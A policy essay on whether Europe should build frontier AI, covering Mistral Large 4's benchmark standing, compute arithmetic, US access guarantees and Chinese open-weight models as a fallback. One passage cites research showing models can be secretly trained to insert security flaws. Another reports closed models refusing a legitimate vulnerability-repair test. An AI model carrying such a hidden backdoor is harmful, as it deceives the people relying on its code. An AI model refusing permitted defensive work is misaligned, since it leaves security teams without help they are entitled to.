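Mensch says Europe already pays American cloud and software companies more than €260 billion a year, roughly 1.4% of the EU's economic output, and he expects AI to add to that. The owner of a closed model decides what it costs, what customers may do with it and how long each version stays available, so European companies that only build applications would get the "leftovers". Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agrees, according to *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). He points to software companies,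 which now spend part of their budgets on AI models instead of engineers' salaries. If the models are American, that money leaves Europe.

Max Junestrand, head of the Swedish company Legora, thinks it is unrealistic to start a competitive frontier laboratory now. He wants Europe to spend its money on finding valuable uses for AI instead of struggling to catch up, according to the Chinese news site Guancha's summary of a Politico report. All three executives are arguing for their own businesses. Mistral and DeepL develop models, while Legora sells lawyers a service built on other companies' models.

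Some economists doubt that model developers will keep most of the profits. In *The smart second mover*, Saa-Requejo argues that the profits might go to chipmakers or to the companies that put AI to work in ordinary businesses. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, expected rival models to converge quickly and saw little point in a race that nobody could lead for long. It would prefer Europe to adapt small models for manufacturing, where American companies have not yet shown how to use AI to raise productivity.

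Whether Europe loses income depends on how much developers compete. Suppose an American model saves a Dutch insurer €10 million a year and the best alternative saves it €7 million. The American company can charge at most €3 million more than the alternative costs. With no alternative, it could charge nearly the full €10 million. The alternative limits the price whether it is French or Chinese. Chinese open-weight models already give European customers much of the bargaining power that Mensch wants Mistral to provide, though this depends on Chinese companies continuing to release them.

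A European model would also keep less of the money in Europe than Mensch implies, because Mistral has to buy its chips from Nvidia.

### How far behind Mistral is

Mistral released its most capable model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into one index. These are some of the scores on the version it introduced on 27 October:

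| Model | Developer's country | Can anyone download the weights? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | No | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | No | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | United States | No | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Yes, since November | 46 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Yes | 26 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 65. Mistral is clearly a long way behind, though Large 4's score of 26 does not mean it is half as good as Gemini, because the points do not measure capability in equal steps.

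Mistral has improved on its own earlier models much faster than it has caught up with its leading rivals. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives the company's best earlier model, Medium 3.5, a score of only 5. In June, before Large 4 came out, the researcher Jonas Geiping said that Mistral had "fallen far behind" over two years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Large 4 closed some of that gap. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) calls it the strongest open-weight model from outside China but places it in the middle of the field overall.

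Large 4 does best at programming. Mistral reports that it scored 19.7%, just ahead of DeepSeek's 19.3%, on a private test of whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code. In a blind comparison that Mistral also published, graders preferred Large 4's code to that of three Chinese models, but they chose Claude Opus 5.5's over Large 4's 78% of the time. European companies therefore have a good domestic programming model that they can run themselves, but they give up some quality by choosing it.

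Open-weight models in general also did worse on the new index. The best of them was 3 points behind the leader on the previous version and 12 points behind on the new one. This weakens the claim in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (March 2026) that open models had reached frontier performance. Private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, so developers have less opportunity to prepare their models for the test. The new tests also cover different skills, so the wider gap does not prove that anybody cheated.

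Mistral has far less money than its American rivals. It raised about €3 billion in September, at a valuation of €21 billion. Anthropic had raised $65 billion in a single round in May, nearly three times Mistral's valuation. Mistral plans to increase its computing capacity sixfold over the next year, which will require more capital.

The United States and China had about 90% of frontier compute in 2025, so Europe's share was below 10%. The EU envoy's target is 15% by 2030. According to *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* (Stanciuc, 2026), a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager set the same target in September. The target is ambitious because the rest of the world is adding compute too. The seven planned gigafactories would have about 700,000 chips in total, while Woodward and Rogoyski report that xAI's Colossus 2 already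 has some 550,000 and is meant to reach a million.

### What 100 million hours of chip time would buy

EFAI's planned 100 million hours of chip time a year equal about 11,400 chips running continuously. Assume that each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which is close to the speed of an Nvidia H100, and that training achieves 40% of this because chips spend time waiting for data. The yearly total is then:

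100 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10<sup>15</sup> operations × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in training. If EFAI devoted its whole allowance to one model, it would have more than enough compute for a training run of that size.

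This is a surprisingly good result for Europe, but a training run is only the last step in developing a model. Researchers first test many ideas on smaller models, and some large runs fail. Epoch AI has estimated that the final training of released models used only a minority of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the final run takes a fifth of the total, for example, a developer would need 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to produce a model with a final run of 10<sup>26</sup>. That would take EFAI about three and a half years.

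Anthropic's researchers also know how to get more from each operation. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, a team using methods two years out of date would need 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to match a model that took Anthropic 10<sup>26</sup>. A European team could reduce this disadvantage by learning from published research and open-weight models, but it would still lack whatever the leading companies keep secret. It could hire people who know those secrets, but at great expense. Staff account for a quarter to half of the cost of developing a frontier model.

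The finished model then needs chips for inference. If EFAI used all its chip time for training, it would have none left to serve ministries. Even then, it would need about eight and a half months to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which a gigafactory with 100,000 similar chips could do in a month. A slow developer's rivals might release two better models before it finished one.

Large 4 is evidence that chips alone are not enough. Mistral trained it on 3,800 of Nvidia's newer chips, so a European company can already train a model with about a trillion weights. Mistral would still need better methods, more experiments or longer training to match Claude's or Kimi's scores. Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, although he thinks better algorithms have recently contributed more to progress.

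His figures make it harder to dismiss a European frontier model as physically impossible. The main difficulties are paying for years of research before and after the training run, and keeping up. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the cost of the final run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and cite projections of one to three billion dollars per model by late 2027. Kaplan's statement suggests that a very efficient developer might spend less than that on training, but a newcomer should not count on being so efficient.

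### If Washington did it again

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states that cannot train frontier models negotiate guaranteed access, run models on domestic computers, keep open-weight models in reserve and share capacity with neighbours. They also want states to invest in skilled people and basic cybersecurity, since most successful attacks still exploit ordinary weaknesses such as unpatched software.

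Suppose the US Commerce Department issued another order like the June 2026 directive, but one that covered all the leading American developers and lasted a year. A hospital's contract with OpenAI would not help, because OpenAI would have to obey the order. Only a promise from the US government could keep the service running. Woodward and Rogoyski want such promises to include published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and a remedy if Washington breaks them.

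In June, the government took two weeks to exempt a first group of trusted partners, and it started with American organisations. If an agreement had already listed European hospitals and cybersecurity agencies, they might have kept their access throughout. The developers would also have to verify those users' accounts before any crisis.

A guarantee is less useful if the US government cuts off access to put pressure on Europe. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute wants to link access to investment in data centres and back the arrangement with credible trade threats. He thinks Europe cannot compete with models like Mythos, however much it invests. Europe's most obvious threat would be to withhold ASML's chipmaking machines. But that would eventually reduce the supply of chips that Europe also needs, and ASML's most advanced machines use light sources made in California, so Washington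 could retaliate. In *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario published the day before the June 2026 directive, Europe loses control of ASML altogether, according to Kaltheuner.

The United States may also ask for something in return, such as the limits on cooperation with China that the Emirates accepted. Even so, an access agreement costs little compared with a data centre, and no other fallback would let Europeans keep using the best models. European governments should seek an agreement but not rely on it.

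### Computers at home

Running Claude on servers in Frankfurt would not protect a German ministry, because another order against access by foreigners could stop it there too.

If the ministry controlled the weights, it could keep working through a year-long ban. It would need few chips by the standards of frontier developers. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on groups of at least 64 chips. At Woodward and Rogoyski's price for a large cluster, each chip costs $30,000 to $50,000 including the equipment around it, so a group of 64 would cost about $2 million to $3 million. A budget of $100 million would buy 30 to 50 such groups, not counting electricity and staff. That could be enough for a government's most sensitive work but not for every business in the country.

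Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer uses about 5 megawatts, while a frontier training cluster uses 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski think that Britain is right to spend on inference and on testing models instead of pursuing parity, and that its remaining problem is mainly diplomatic.

A fallback also has to work when it is needed. Software built on Claude may fail if an organisation replaces Claude with Kimi, because the two models follow instructions differently. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise organisations to practise switching regularly. They also recommend having an open-weight model and at least two suppliers, preferably in different producer states, which for most European organisations means including a Chinese supplier.

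### Chinese models as insurance

How good this insurance is depends on when Europe needs it. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports results from a test of office work that rates models with Elo scores, as in chess. Claude Fable 5 scored 1574 and Kimi K3 scored 1543, so under the usual Elo formula Kimi K3 would win about 46% of direct comparisons. But Moonshot released Kimi K3 only in July. Its predecessor, one of the leading open-weight models when the June order arrived, scored 816 and would have won just over 1% of comparisons with Claude Fable 5.

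By late October the best open-weight model was 12 points behind on the main index. An organisation that switched to an open-weight model would now lose quality but could still do a lot of useful work. Speed and cost may be bigger problems. Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task on the office test and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

Kimi K3 is also a weaker substitute in cybersecurity, the field that worried officials in June. British and American government testers measured how well models could turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The best closed models ran their own code on the target in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the best closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would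 not get the same performance from them. Defenders need similar skills to find and fix flaws, so a European agency that fell back on Kimi K3 could miss weaknesses that an attacker with a better model would find.

Using a Chinese model also carries political and security risks. Running the weights on an isolated European server keeps users' data away from the developer, but the model may still refuse questions about Chinese politics or repeat official claims. This matters more to a school or a broadcaster than to an engineer checking code, whose greater worry is that the model was secretly trained to insert security flaws, which Hubinger and colleagues showed is possible. There is no evidence that Moonshot or DeepSeek has done this, but a ministry should test a model and have people or other software check the code it writes before using that code on a power grid.

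The supply of open Chinese models could also stop. Beijing's draft export rules from October would make open releases easy in most cases, but officials could change them. Chinese companies might decide that giving away their best models is no longer good for business. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen argues that nobody should rely on commercial companies to keep releasing open models, and that Europe needs several providers of its own.

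The United States could make Chinese models harder for Europeans to use. In July, after reports that Washington was considering restrictions, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and other companies published a defence of open-weight models, arguing that defenders need systems as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic were lobbying on the other side. Many customers use large open models through cloud companies, often American ones that would have to obey a ban. European governments that already had the weights on their own hardware could keep using them, but their copies would fall further behind newer models each year.

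*Europe 2031* describes a scenario in which Washington and Beijing both ban open models. That would be the worst case for this strategy, because Europe could not rely on either country for the next generation of open models. A joint ban seems unlikely while the two governments compete for foreign customers, but each might separately decide that its most capable models are too dangerous to publish.

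### What Mistral is worth as a fallback

Mistral's Large 4 becomes much more valuable if Chinese developers stop releasing open models. Mistral is marketing it to businesses that worry about losing access to closed AI, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, Fortune, 2026). It has 1.05 trillion weights, so at one byte each, 14 H100 chips could hold it, compared with 35 for Kimi K3. A hospital or ministry could afford to run its own copy. But cloud companies need a separate licence from Mistral to sell it as a service. European governments that want Large 4 as a reserve should arrange those licences before a crisis.

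Mistral's cybersecurity results are better than its overall score suggests. Large 4 scored 51% on an index of finding, reproducing and repairing software flaws, ahead of Kimi K3's 41% but behind DeepSeek's 57%. On one of the tests, it scored 82%, the highest of any model. Maier notes that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero on that test because they refused to do the task. The test is therefore a poor measure of which model is most skilled, but the refusals matter to security teams, who need a model that will do the work.

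A weaker European model may be more useful to some defenders than a better one that refuses their requests or that a foreign government can withdraw. This is a better argument for Mistral than Mensch's warning about the trade balance, and it does not require Europe to have the best model in the world.

Sharing resources would help Europe keep such a model up to date. The Italian company Domyn leads a group that is training a model for the whole continent in all the EU's official languages. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants to go further, with an "Airbus moment" in which countries invest jointly in models, chip design and efficient computing. The planned gigafactories could provide the compute, but governments would need to agree in advance who gets it in an emergency, for example if Poland's hospitals and France's armed forces lost access to their American models on the same day and needed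 the same chips.

Lawfare describes a middle option, "AI latency", by analogy with countries that could build a nuclear weapon quickly but have not done so. Europe would keep enough chips, expertise and institutions to produce a "good enough" model if it lost access to better ones. This would not have helped in June 2026, because the restrictions ended after 18 days and the training run in the EFAI example would take about a month even in a gigafactory. It would help in a dispute that lasted a year or more, provided open-weight models kept services running in the meantime.

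Latency is hard to maintain because people who build models lose their skills, or leave, if they have nothing to build. Europe would have to train new models regularly to keep the ability to train one in an emergency. Mistral already does this, mostly with investors' money, and governments could help sustain it by paying for Large 4 as a tested reserve for critical services. This would cost far more than storing a Chinese model, but far less than trying to overtake Anthropic. Even if von der Leyen accepted that Europe will not lead the frontier, she would still have good reason to keep a European developer within a year or two of it.
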